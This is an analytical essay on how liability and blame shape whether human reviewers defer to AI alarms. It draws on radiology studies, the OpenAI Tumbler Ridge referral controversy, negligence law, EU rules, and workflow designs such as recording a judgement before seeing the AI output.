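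The German screening study supports the same conclusion, although radiologists there chose when to use the software. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it, and found more cancers with it. They also rejected more alerts than they accepted, which is unlikely if they saw every dismissal as a threat to their careers. A simpler explanation is that good software helped them, and that they dismissed its alerts when they saw reason to in the images.

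Blame may still matter where it is heavier. Swedish patients can claim compensation without proving that a doctor was negligent, and radiologists there usually share with colleagues the decision to recall a woman for more tests. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads a mammogram alone, and patients often sue over missed cancers. If blame makes radiologists defer to software, the same software should increase false alarms more in American clinics than in Swedish ones, even if it is equally accurate in both.

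## Flagged ChatGPT accounts and referrals to police

OpenAI's software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence, and trained staff review what it flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these reviewers can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which may end in a report to the police. In one case OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and the user later killed eight people.

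### The decision in June 2025

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that software detected the account in June 2025. People then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI discovered only after the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 that the user had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

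The letter doesn't mention any disagreement among staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says about a dozen employees discussed the conversations and some urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it. According to The Next Web (2026), the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", while leadership applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold".

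The company only partly overrode the alarm. The staff agreed that something was wrong, and the company closed the account but declined to take the more drastic step of calling the police. The people involved also disagreed more with one another than with the alarm. But they clearly did not defer to it, since they argued about what the user had written and the company then chose not to report the user.

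### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school during the attack filed 30 more complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), these complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. It makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

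British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, says the province also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. It wants damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

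Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him and public relations played no part. In his statement as Bond quotes it, he does not deny that some staff wanted to call the police. So there is fairly good support for the claim that staff debated the decision internally, but who settled the debate and why is in dispute.

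The conversations would help show whether the decision was reasonable, but they are not public. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give them to the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The company has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents on the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

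The alarm makes OpenAI's position much harder to defend, because the company can't claim ignorance. The accusations in these reports centre on the account the software flagged, rather than the second account, which it missed. This is consistent with people assigning extra blame for overriding an alarm, although the user may simply have written more alarming things in the first account.

### Pressure to report more

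Canadian ministers met OpenAI staff on 24 February, two weeks after the attack. Solomon said afterwards that "of course a failure" had occurred, according to *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (Taylor, 2026). BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if the company discovered it now.

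In March Solomon went further and asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess whether to refer to the police any message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon later said OpenAI would do so, but a company spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). By late April Altman had apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. The demands in these accounts were all for more reporting, and none concerned people whom OpenAI might have reported by mistake.

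The referral criteria moved in the same direction. An earlier policy statement, quoted by Futurism, said OpenAI "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Under the April 2026 version, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm. The user no longer needs to have mentioned a target, a method or a time, so reviewers can refer a case on weaker evidence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

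Public anger can't explain all of this, because O'Leary's letter says OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the attack. Public anger probably better explains the letter's new promises, which include direct contacts with Canadian police, further work on the criteria and regular reassessment of the detection software's thresholds.

OpenAI's staff had also argued about reporting in general. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of another Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting at which employees pushed to alert the authorities more often than the 15 to 30 times a year that was then typical, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. A company can also be blamed for reporting too much. Futurism's article raised the danger of "swatting", in which someone makes violent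 threats in another person's name to send armed police to that person's door. Before the attack, the worry about over-reporting seems to have carried more weight, although a child's death is a much stronger argument in public than a user's resentment of a police visit.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. At that rate it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30. The earlier figure comes from a newspaper and may not count the same things, so the increase may not reflect a much lower threshold for referral. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI's post gave no total for any earlier quarter. The post also omitted how many users or conversations the referrals came from and how many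 led to arrests or charges.

Even a reliable comparison with an earlier quarter would be weak evidence about staff's judgement without the number of alarms they reviewed. The table shows two hypothetical ways that referrals could have risen to 200 a quarter. Both start with staff reviewing 600 alarms a quarter and referring six, which fits the reported annual range.

| | Alarms reviewed | Referrals | Share referred |
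|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier quarter | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| More alarms, same threshold | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Same alarms, lower threshold | 600 | 200 | 33% |

In the second row, the staff judge flagged cases as they did before, but the software flags more cases. This is quite possible, since OpenAI has promised to keep reassessing the software's thresholds. In the third row, the staff refer a third of the cases they see, perhaps because the new criteria require it or because they are afraid to dismiss anything.

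The share of referrals that prove unfounded matters just as much. If 150 of the 200 users were planning an attack, the new policy is a great success. If only two were, it drew police attention to 198 people who posed no threat, some of whom may have been writing fiction or venting anger. Police can sometimes tell the difference, for example by finding weapons or a written plan. But if officers visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a threat. This is a milder form of the problem with jailed defendants.

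OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but gives no count of referrals over violence. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not said which figures the report will contain. If it covers only those six months, it will provide no baseline from before the attack.

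### People reported by mistake

OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and cites two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, as Rijo describes it, is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

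The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is innocent and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, which could change how his words read. The referral may have saved a child's life if the farmer meant what he wrote. Otherwise, an innocent man was detained for almost two months, and OpenAI is citing a false alarm as a success. Counting back from his release, his detention began around 20 June, so the referral apparently came before the third quarter.

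There is little other public evidence of harm from mistaken referrals. Futurism's article warned of swatting, but that fear is not based on a documented case. This lack of evidence is a weak reason to think mistakes are rare, because OpenAI has published no count of unfounded referrals, and people who have had an awkward police visit may not know that OpenAI prompted it or may not want others to find out. Families of people killed after a missed referral, by contrast, have strong reasons to speak publicly.

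### Whether the threshold is now right

OpenAI's statement that it would now report the June 2025 account to police shows that its criteria have changed, but not that they have improved. Judging that would require knowing how many equally worrying accounts were not followed by an attack. Suppose 1,000 accounts looked equally worrying and one of the users went on to kill. Reporting all of them would be worthwhile if missing a killer were at least 999 times as bad as making a mistaken referral. If police could prevent only half of such attacks, missing a killer would have to be about 2,000 times as bad. Nobody knows what police would have done with a warning eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

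Many people would accept either ratio if a mistaken referral meant a short conversation with an officer. If it meant 54 days in custody, the 999 mistakes would add up to almost 148 years of detention. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on what the police do with a referral, which differs between countries and is outside OpenAI's control. The old threshold may well have been too high, but changing it after a disaster doesn't guarantee that the new one is right. The outcry would have been the same whether the June decision was careless or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

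OpenAI also has responses that do less harm than a police referral when a flag is wrong, so a low threshold is easier to justify for them. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence.

None of this shows whether individual reviewers now defer to the software. The lawsuits target OpenAI and Altman, and the employees who wanted to call the police have been publicly vindicated. The strongest new pressure is therefore on the managers, who have good reason to approve whatever their staff recommend. But reviewers may feel pressure too. Kwon said they know they may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives", and no change in liability would remove that burden. Workload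 could also cause deference. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

More referrals could also mean that reviewers have become more cautious about everything they read, like banks threatened with heavier fines. OpenAI could distinguish this from deference by giving two groups of reviewers the same conversations and telling only one group that the software had rated the conversations high-risk. If that group referred many more than the software's record of accuracy would justify, it would be deferring to the software. If both groups referred the same number, but more than reviewers did in 2025, they would have become more cautious without relying on the software.

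## What liability rules reward and how they could change

If a radiologist dismisses a correct AI alarm and the patient sues, the court applies the ordinary rules of negligence, not a special law about AI. The patient has to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty, so most disputes are about the other two points. A radiologist breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful professional would have done.

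English courts apply this standard through two leading cases, Bolam and Bolitho, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, says in guidance last updated in September 2026 that these cases still govern care involving AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) also concludes that Bolam still applies. No English judgment has yet clarified what the test requires of a doctor who uses an AI tool. One may take a while, because 99.8% of clinical negligence cases in 2024–25 never went to trial, according to NHS Resolution.

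A logged alarm helps the patient's lawyer argue breach, because it shows that the abnormality was detectable and that the radiologist knew where to look. It also helps prove causation, because it establishes a date on which treatment could have begun. But the log can help the radiologist too. If it shows that the software marked 40 harmless spots that week and gave this one a low score, an expert witness can explain why a careful reader would have dismissed it.

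The rules of proof make it much harder to sue over a false alarm. Civil courts generally require a patient to show that the error more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose one in five of the tumours removed after screening would never have caused harm. Each patient then has an 80% chance of having needed her operation. Without other evidence, no patient can prove that hers was unnecessary, so every claim fails even though a fifth of the patients did not need surgery.

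### Unusual advice and superior machines

Legal scholars have made two opposed predictions about how negligence law will affect doctors who use AI. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) pointed out that the law protects doctors who give standard care. A doctor who follows an AI system's advice to give an unusual treatment may be liable if it injures the patient, but a doctor who ignores the advice and gives the usual treatment is normally safe from liability, even if the advice was right. As MedTech Dive reported, they concluded that doctors have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

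In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that once machines were demonstrably better at diagnosis, courts would come to treat the machine's diagnosis as the standard of care. A doctor who overrode it would take "a terrible malpractice risk", and her insurer would be reluctant to let her. They point to aviation, where a court may infer negligence if a pilot switches from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. A patient whose doctor followed a wrong diagnosis from the machine would find it harder to win a malpractice case, because following the machine would be normal practice.

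Froomkin and his co-authors worry about what this would do to medicine over several decades. If doctors stop making their own diagnoses, they may lose the skill, and future systems will learn mostly from the decisions of earlier ones. An error shared by all the systems might then go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites some early evidence of lost skill from a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

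Both predictions can be right, because they concern different kinds of advice and different stages of adoption.

| What the AI system recommends | While using AI is optional | Once AI is part of standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care, such as a recall | Following is safe; refusing is risky if careful colleagues would have acted | Following is safe; refusing needs a good reason |
| Unusual care, such as an untested use of a drug | Following is risky; refusing is safe | Following is safer; refusing may become risky |

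Most alarms belong in the first row, because a recall or a second scan is ordinary care and a doctor can confirm almost any alarm without departing from accepted practice. The law already gives her a reason to confirm, even if the machine is no better than she is. The mock-jury ratings of chemotherapy decisions fit this, since people objected most consistently to doctors who rejected advice to give standard care.

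The move to the right-hand column will probably happen one task at a time. Many American courts accept what a respectable minority of doctors do, which should protect doctors who work without AI for some years after most of their colleagues have adopted it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz argues that a better average record should not by itself oblige a doctor to rely on a system. In Berz's view, that duty arises only if the doctor's institution has endorsed the system and the doctor knows enough about it to judge whether its advice suits the patient. A hospital that never told its radiologists how often the software was wrong would then have little basis for blaming one who distrusted it.

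Doctors may start deferring to AI before any court requires it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) describes the pressure on a doctor who expects a court to judge her, with hindsight, by what the AI system could detect. The English guidance is more balanced. It lists whether the clinician failed to apply her own judgement among the questions likely to arise in a lawsuit, and it advises staff to record their reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations.

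### Moral crumple zones and duties to warn

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide even though the system had not warned her, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received probation. She was neglecting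 her job, but Htin regards such complacency as a predictable result of the role the company gave her.

Htin also describes social workers who use risk scores in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child dies, and for enforcing bias if they follow a score that proves biased. This is unfair to the social workers, but if the blame is equal either way, it gives them no special reason to follow the score.

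Some laws deliberately attach more blame to one kind of error than to another. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but decided he was rational and let him go. The head of psychiatry told staff to take no further steps. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

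California's legislature later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police meets the duty and cannot be held liable for damages. She is therefore fully protected if she reports a threat that proves empty, but much less protected if she dismisses one that proves real. It is unclear whether courts would impose a similar duty on an AI company, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may test this. OpenAI's current criteria go further than the statute because they don't require the user to have mentioned a target.

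Requiring therapists to warn about violent patients may not reduce violence. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced this duty at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. Edwards suggests that patients may avoid therapy, or therapists may avoid asking about violent thoughts, if they know the answers could go to the police. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that punishing only misses will prevent them.

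### European rules in late 2026

European lawmakers have done more to regulate AI than to settle who pays when a reviewer makes a mistake. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive, which now covers software, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products even if the manufacturers were not at fault. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

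A patient could claim under the directive if a defect made the software overlook her tumour. The directive will rarely help if the software found the tumour and a radiologist dismissed the alarm, because then the product worked. It also doesn't cover every harm a false alarm can cause, since it compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A defendant jailed for a month because of a faulty risk score, for example, could not claim for the lost month alone.

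The European Commission dropped a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, from its work programme in February 2025. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about AI systems and prove causation in fault-based claims. But its preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, on the ground that a human decision is no harder to trace when AI is involved, so the directive would not have changed the reviewer's position even if it had passed.

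Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices.

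Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to override the system, but it doesn't protect her if she overrides it wrongly. Bauer points out that a regulator can easily see whether an employer assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could overrule the machine in practice. An employer could therefore satisfy an inspector with a reviewer who is too afraid to dismiss any alarm.

### Protection for reviewers who record their reasons

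Reforms could reduce the extra penalty for overriding, move it to someone else or offset it with a penalty for false alarms.

| Reform | Reviewer's penalty for dismissing a correct alarm | Reviewer's penalty for confirming a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for documented reasons | Falls | Little change |
| Liability for the hospital or employer | Becomes whatever the employer imposes | Becomes whatever the employer imposes |
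| Liability for the AI maker | Little change | Falls |
| No-fault compensation | Loses the lawsuit, keeps discipline and publicity | Loses the lawsuit, keeps discipline and publicity |
| Compensation for victims of false alarms | No change | Rises if the cost reaches the reviewer |

Froomkin and colleagues consider the most direct reform, a rule that overriding an AI system is not malpractice unless the doctor was grossly negligent. The doctor would still have to consult the system and could still be liable for following it when she should have overridden it. They also consider barring the machine's diagnosis from evidence, but expect jurors would soon learn to ask what it was.

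Their main objection is that doctors would override the AI too often. Patients whose doctors wrongly dismissed a correct AI diagnosis would be worse off than under current law. They prefer to define the standard of care as an AI system plus meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could not win merely by showing that the doctor disagreed with the machine, but the doctor would still have to show that her decision was reasonable. This answers the objection fairly well, but courts would have to work out how much review counts as "meaningful", and patients would pay for doctors whom a cheaper system might do without.

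Under the threshold model, protection could encourage carelessness. In the earlier example of 100 alarms, the reviewer lost 1 from a false alarm and 4 from a miss. Suppose a law removes the extra penalty for overriding and also shields her from most ordinary blame, so she now loses only 1 from a miss. Her threshold rises from 20% to 50%. She still acts on the 20 alarms with a 60% chance of being real and dismisses the other 80, so her decisions look as good as before. But she no longer has a reason to check older records for the 30 alarms with a 10% chance of being real. That check was worth 0.27 per alarm to society, but it is worth nothing to her because even a worrying result would only raise the probability to her 50% threshold.

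A badly designed shield can do more harm than the blame it removes. If the shield reduced her cost of a miss to less than about 0.67, she would dismiss even the likely threats. The social cost would be 64, compared with 39 when she faced an extra penalty of 15.

A better law would waive the extra penalty only if the reviewer had checked the alarm and recorded what she found. The table shows how much the records check would be worth to her per alarm, before subtracting her effort.

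| Chance of a threat | No extra penalty | Extra penalty of 15 | Penalty waived after a recorded check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

With the waiver, she has more reason to check every group of alarms than under the unconditional penalty, and once she has checked, she weighs the two errors correctly. The drawback, shown in the bottom row, is that she would also check the 50 least likely alarms to earn the protection. Checking those has no value to society, because she should dismiss them whatever the result. The waiver would also fail if a few words were enough to earn it, since a radiologist could write "probably benign" as easily as Kentucky's judges could say "flight risk". The law would have to require evidence of the check itself, such as the earlier image she used for comparison.

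Experience with similar laws suggests the effects would be modest. A malpractice safe harbour protects doctors from liability if they meet a stated condition, usually that they followed an official guideline. Maine tried this in the 1990s for four specialties, including radiology, but doctors hardly ever used the defence. In 2014 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 past claims in Oregon and estimated that a safe harbour would have changed the outcome in about 1% of them. Texas's gross negligence rule for emergency care, which resembles the one Froomkin and colleagues considered, did not reduce scanning.

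The usual kind of safe harbour could even increase deference. If radiologists had a guideline to recall every woman the software flagged, the safe harbour would protect those who confirmed alarms but not those who dismissed them. The AI safe harbours that Htin describes don't help reviewers either. A Texas law, for example, protects developers who follow a recognised framework for managing risk.

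### Liability for hospitals and AI makers

Another option is to keep total liability the same and change who bears it. Price and Cohen, in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur on their premises. An AI system may perform well in one hospital and badly in another, and a hospital can monitor this better than a single doctor can. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld information the hospital needs.

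A hospital also sees thousands of cases, so it can count both the needless procedures its radiologists prevent by overriding alarms and the cancers they miss. A radiologist who has been through one lawsuit may find it hard to think beyond that case. But an American hospital often earns money from extra tests and would still pay for misses, so it might respond to the new liability by ordering its staff to confirm every alarm. Its radiologists would then defer to alarms for fear of breaking the hospital's rules instead of for fear of a lawsuit.

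England already has much of this arrangement. According to the National Audit Office (2025), state indemnity schemes cover NHS hospitals and general practitioners. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS organisation rather than the AI maker, and Clyde & Co write that hospital trusts will have a duty of care that they cannot delegate. Trusts also have reason to avoid needless scans because their budgets are limited. But English doctors worry about their own exposure. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, warned that doctors should not automatically absorb liability for tools that others built or installed. The state schemes also don't pay to defend criminal charges, and a doctor can lose her licence regardless of who pays the damages.

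Making the AI maker liable would do little to reduce the fear of overriding its alarms. When a radiologist dismisses a correct alarm, the maker can point out that its product found the tumour. Maker liability mostly protects people who follow wrong advice, which makes agreeing with the AI more attractive.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem. An expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that benefits her but harms a client if conditions are bad. An AI system advises her, but some of its advice is hallucinated, which in the model makes it no better than a coin toss. If 20% of the advice is hallucinated, the system is still right 90% of the time, because half of its guesses are correct. The expert can pay to check whether the advice is sound.

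An expert who is liable for the harm has the right incentive to check the AI system's recommendation. If the developer is liable instead, the expert risks only her reputation. Suppose the risky option's benefit is worth 1 to her, the harm to the client is 5 and the damage to her reputation is 0.5. When the system recommends that option, she gains at least 0.5 by agreeing, however dangerous it is, so she has no reason to check. An expert who cares more about her reputation may avoid the system altogether, because she knows she will have little incentive to check it.

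Developer liability also has an advantage, because only a developer that pays for errors has a reason to invest in preventing them. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert who uses the technology liable is better only if it gets her to check and her checks matter enough. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need checks, the developer should be liable. Before that point, a modest improvement in the technology can do harm, because the expert may stop checking while her checks are still worthwhile.

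They also examine a compromise in which the developer pays unless the expert failed to check. Full expert liability is then best in fewer situations, but a court would need evidence of whether the expert had checked. In all these versions, disagreeing with the system doesn't increase the expert's liability for a given harm. The case for making her liable is therefore weaker where overriding the system brings extra blame.

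Some makers already accept liability for systems that work without a reviewer. Digital Diagnostics, whose software screens people with diabetes for eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes. This makes sense if a reviewer would have confirmed every result anyway. It also means no reviewer is blamed for the system's errors, and patients know whom to sue.

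### Compensation without blame

New Zealand has largely eliminated lawsuits over medical injuries. Since 1974 a public scheme has compensated people injured in accidents, who in return cannot sue for compensatory damages. Since 2005 patients have not had to show that anyone made a medical error. Sweden's patient insurance pays for avoidable injuries, and the test is typically whether an experienced specialist would have prevented them. An ignored alarm could still help a Swedish patient's claim, but payment doesn't depend on finding the doctor negligent.

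No-fault schemes should reduce the fear of overriding alarms if lawsuits are its main cause, but they leave other kinds of blame in place. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints and can find that a doctor breached a patient's rights. Some New Zealand doctors who had received complaints told Wayne Cunningham and Susan Dovey that they practised more defensively afterwards. No-fault schemes also can't pay people who never learn that an alarm was false, although a woman injured by a needless biopsy may find it easier to claim if she doesn't have to prove negligence.

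Compensation for false alarms would give whoever pays it a reason to avoid them. Germany pays people who are acquitted after pretrial detention €75 for each day in custody, plus any financial losses. At that rate, the Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in detention after OpenAI's referral would receive €4,050 if a court cleared him. But an acquittal doesn't show that the detention was a false alarm, because the defendant might still have fled or offended if released.

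A government could avoid that problem by paying everyone on whom a reviewer acts, whether or not the alarm was right. Suppose each confirmed alarm costs the reviewer's department a fee, t, and she cares about the fee as much as the department does. Her threshold becomes

(c1 + t) / (c1 + c2 + D)

With the usual costs and an extra penalty of 15, a fee of 1, equal to the harm of one false alarm, raises her threshold only from 5% to 10%. Restoring it to 20% requires a fee of 3. Few governments would pay that much to people who may have been dangerous or ill.

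Setting the right fee also requires knowing how large the extra penalty is. If the penalty were only 1.3, the rough guess based on the brain bleed experiment, a fee of 3 would raise her threshold to about 63%. She would then dismiss all 100 alarms, including the 20 that were more likely than not to be real.

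## Working arrangements that protect independent judgement

Employers can change how reviewers work without waiting for a new law. The simplest change is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI system's result. This mainly addresses deference that comes from inattention or a wish to save effort, because she has to examine the case herself. It may also help her in court, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the alarm.

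### Judging before seeing the AI result

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI system's results together with the X-rays. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the results and could then revise it. When the system flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

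The difference is larger among findings near the 60% confidence level at which the system raised a flag. Findings just above and just below that level were about equally suspicious, so comparing them shows the influence of the flag itself. The flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if they saw the system's results at once, but only 11 points more likely if they had answered first.

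Answering before seeing the results did not improve diagnoses. Accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for those who saw the results at once, while the AI system alone scored 94%. On the clearer findings, answering first seemed to help when the system was wrong but hurt when it was right. The study had so few participants that these small differences could be due to chance.

Answering first added little time, with a median of 152 seconds per image compared with 139. The bigger drawback was that the radiologists then made little use of the system's advice. They revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the system disagreed, and they rated its advice as less useful.

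The flags had the most influence on non-critical findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fear of missing something dangerous should have produced a larger gap for critical findings, so inattention better explains the deference here. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and nobody in the study risked a lawsuit.

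*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked on difficult written cases, found a slight advantage for the opposite order. Doctors who saw the AI system's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the opinion first scored about nine points higher. With ordinary reference sources, doctors scored only 75%, well below the AI system alone, so relying on the system did them little harm.

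The trial also raised the opposite problem, an AI opinion that depends on the doctor's and is therefore a poor check on it. Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A hospital can prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer from the system until it has produced its own. The system in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is instead instructed to ask the doctor whether she wants to share her assessment, and to analyse the case without it if she declines.

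Reviewers who record a judgement first may still abandon it. The radiologists studied by Pesapane and colleagues often gave up a correct first reading after seeing wrong advice. A reviewer who fears blame can do this on purpose, marking a scan as clear and then confirming the alarm when she sees it. Her manager can at least see that she changed her answer. But if she expects a lawyer to use her first answer against her, she may mark every doubtful scan as suspicious from the start.

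### Prompts that force people to think

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with an explanation to three designs meant to make people think. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

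When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary advice and 48% with the three designs. They answered 8% of these questions correctly with ordinary advice and 27% with the designs, but people who had no AI got 49% right. Across all questions, people were right 56% of the time with ordinary advice and 57% with the designs. The designs must therefore have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points on these figures.

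People who liked a system more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a survey of staff preferences is a poor way to choose between designs. Some prompts that guide reflection may help more. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

Giving people more information about the advice looks less promising. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed displays led people to agree with the AI more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so a design that only encouraged overrides would have made their decisions worse.

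### Leaving out uncertain recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the system's output. If a reviewer is afraid to dismiss alarms, the designer can set the system to raise fewer of them and can add a third output, "don't know", for borderline cases. This addresses blame because nobody can accuse the reviewer of going against advice she didn't receive.

From the third output, "don't know", she also learns that a case is borderline, which she could not learn from a system that only raises an alarm or stays silent. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if "don't know" carries no extra penalty, a designer can always choose the outputs so that the person and the machine together do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

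In the earlier example of 100 alarms, a reviewer who faces an extra penalty of 95 for a wrong override confirms everything, at a cost to society of 84. Suppose the software rates 60 of the 100 cases as borderline, and her own evidence gives five of these a 60% chance of being real, 15 a 10% chance and 40 a 2% chance. If the software returns "don't know" for all 60 and the penalty no longer applies to them, she acts on only the five likely threats. The total cost falls to about 41, most of it from the 40 alarms the software still raises.

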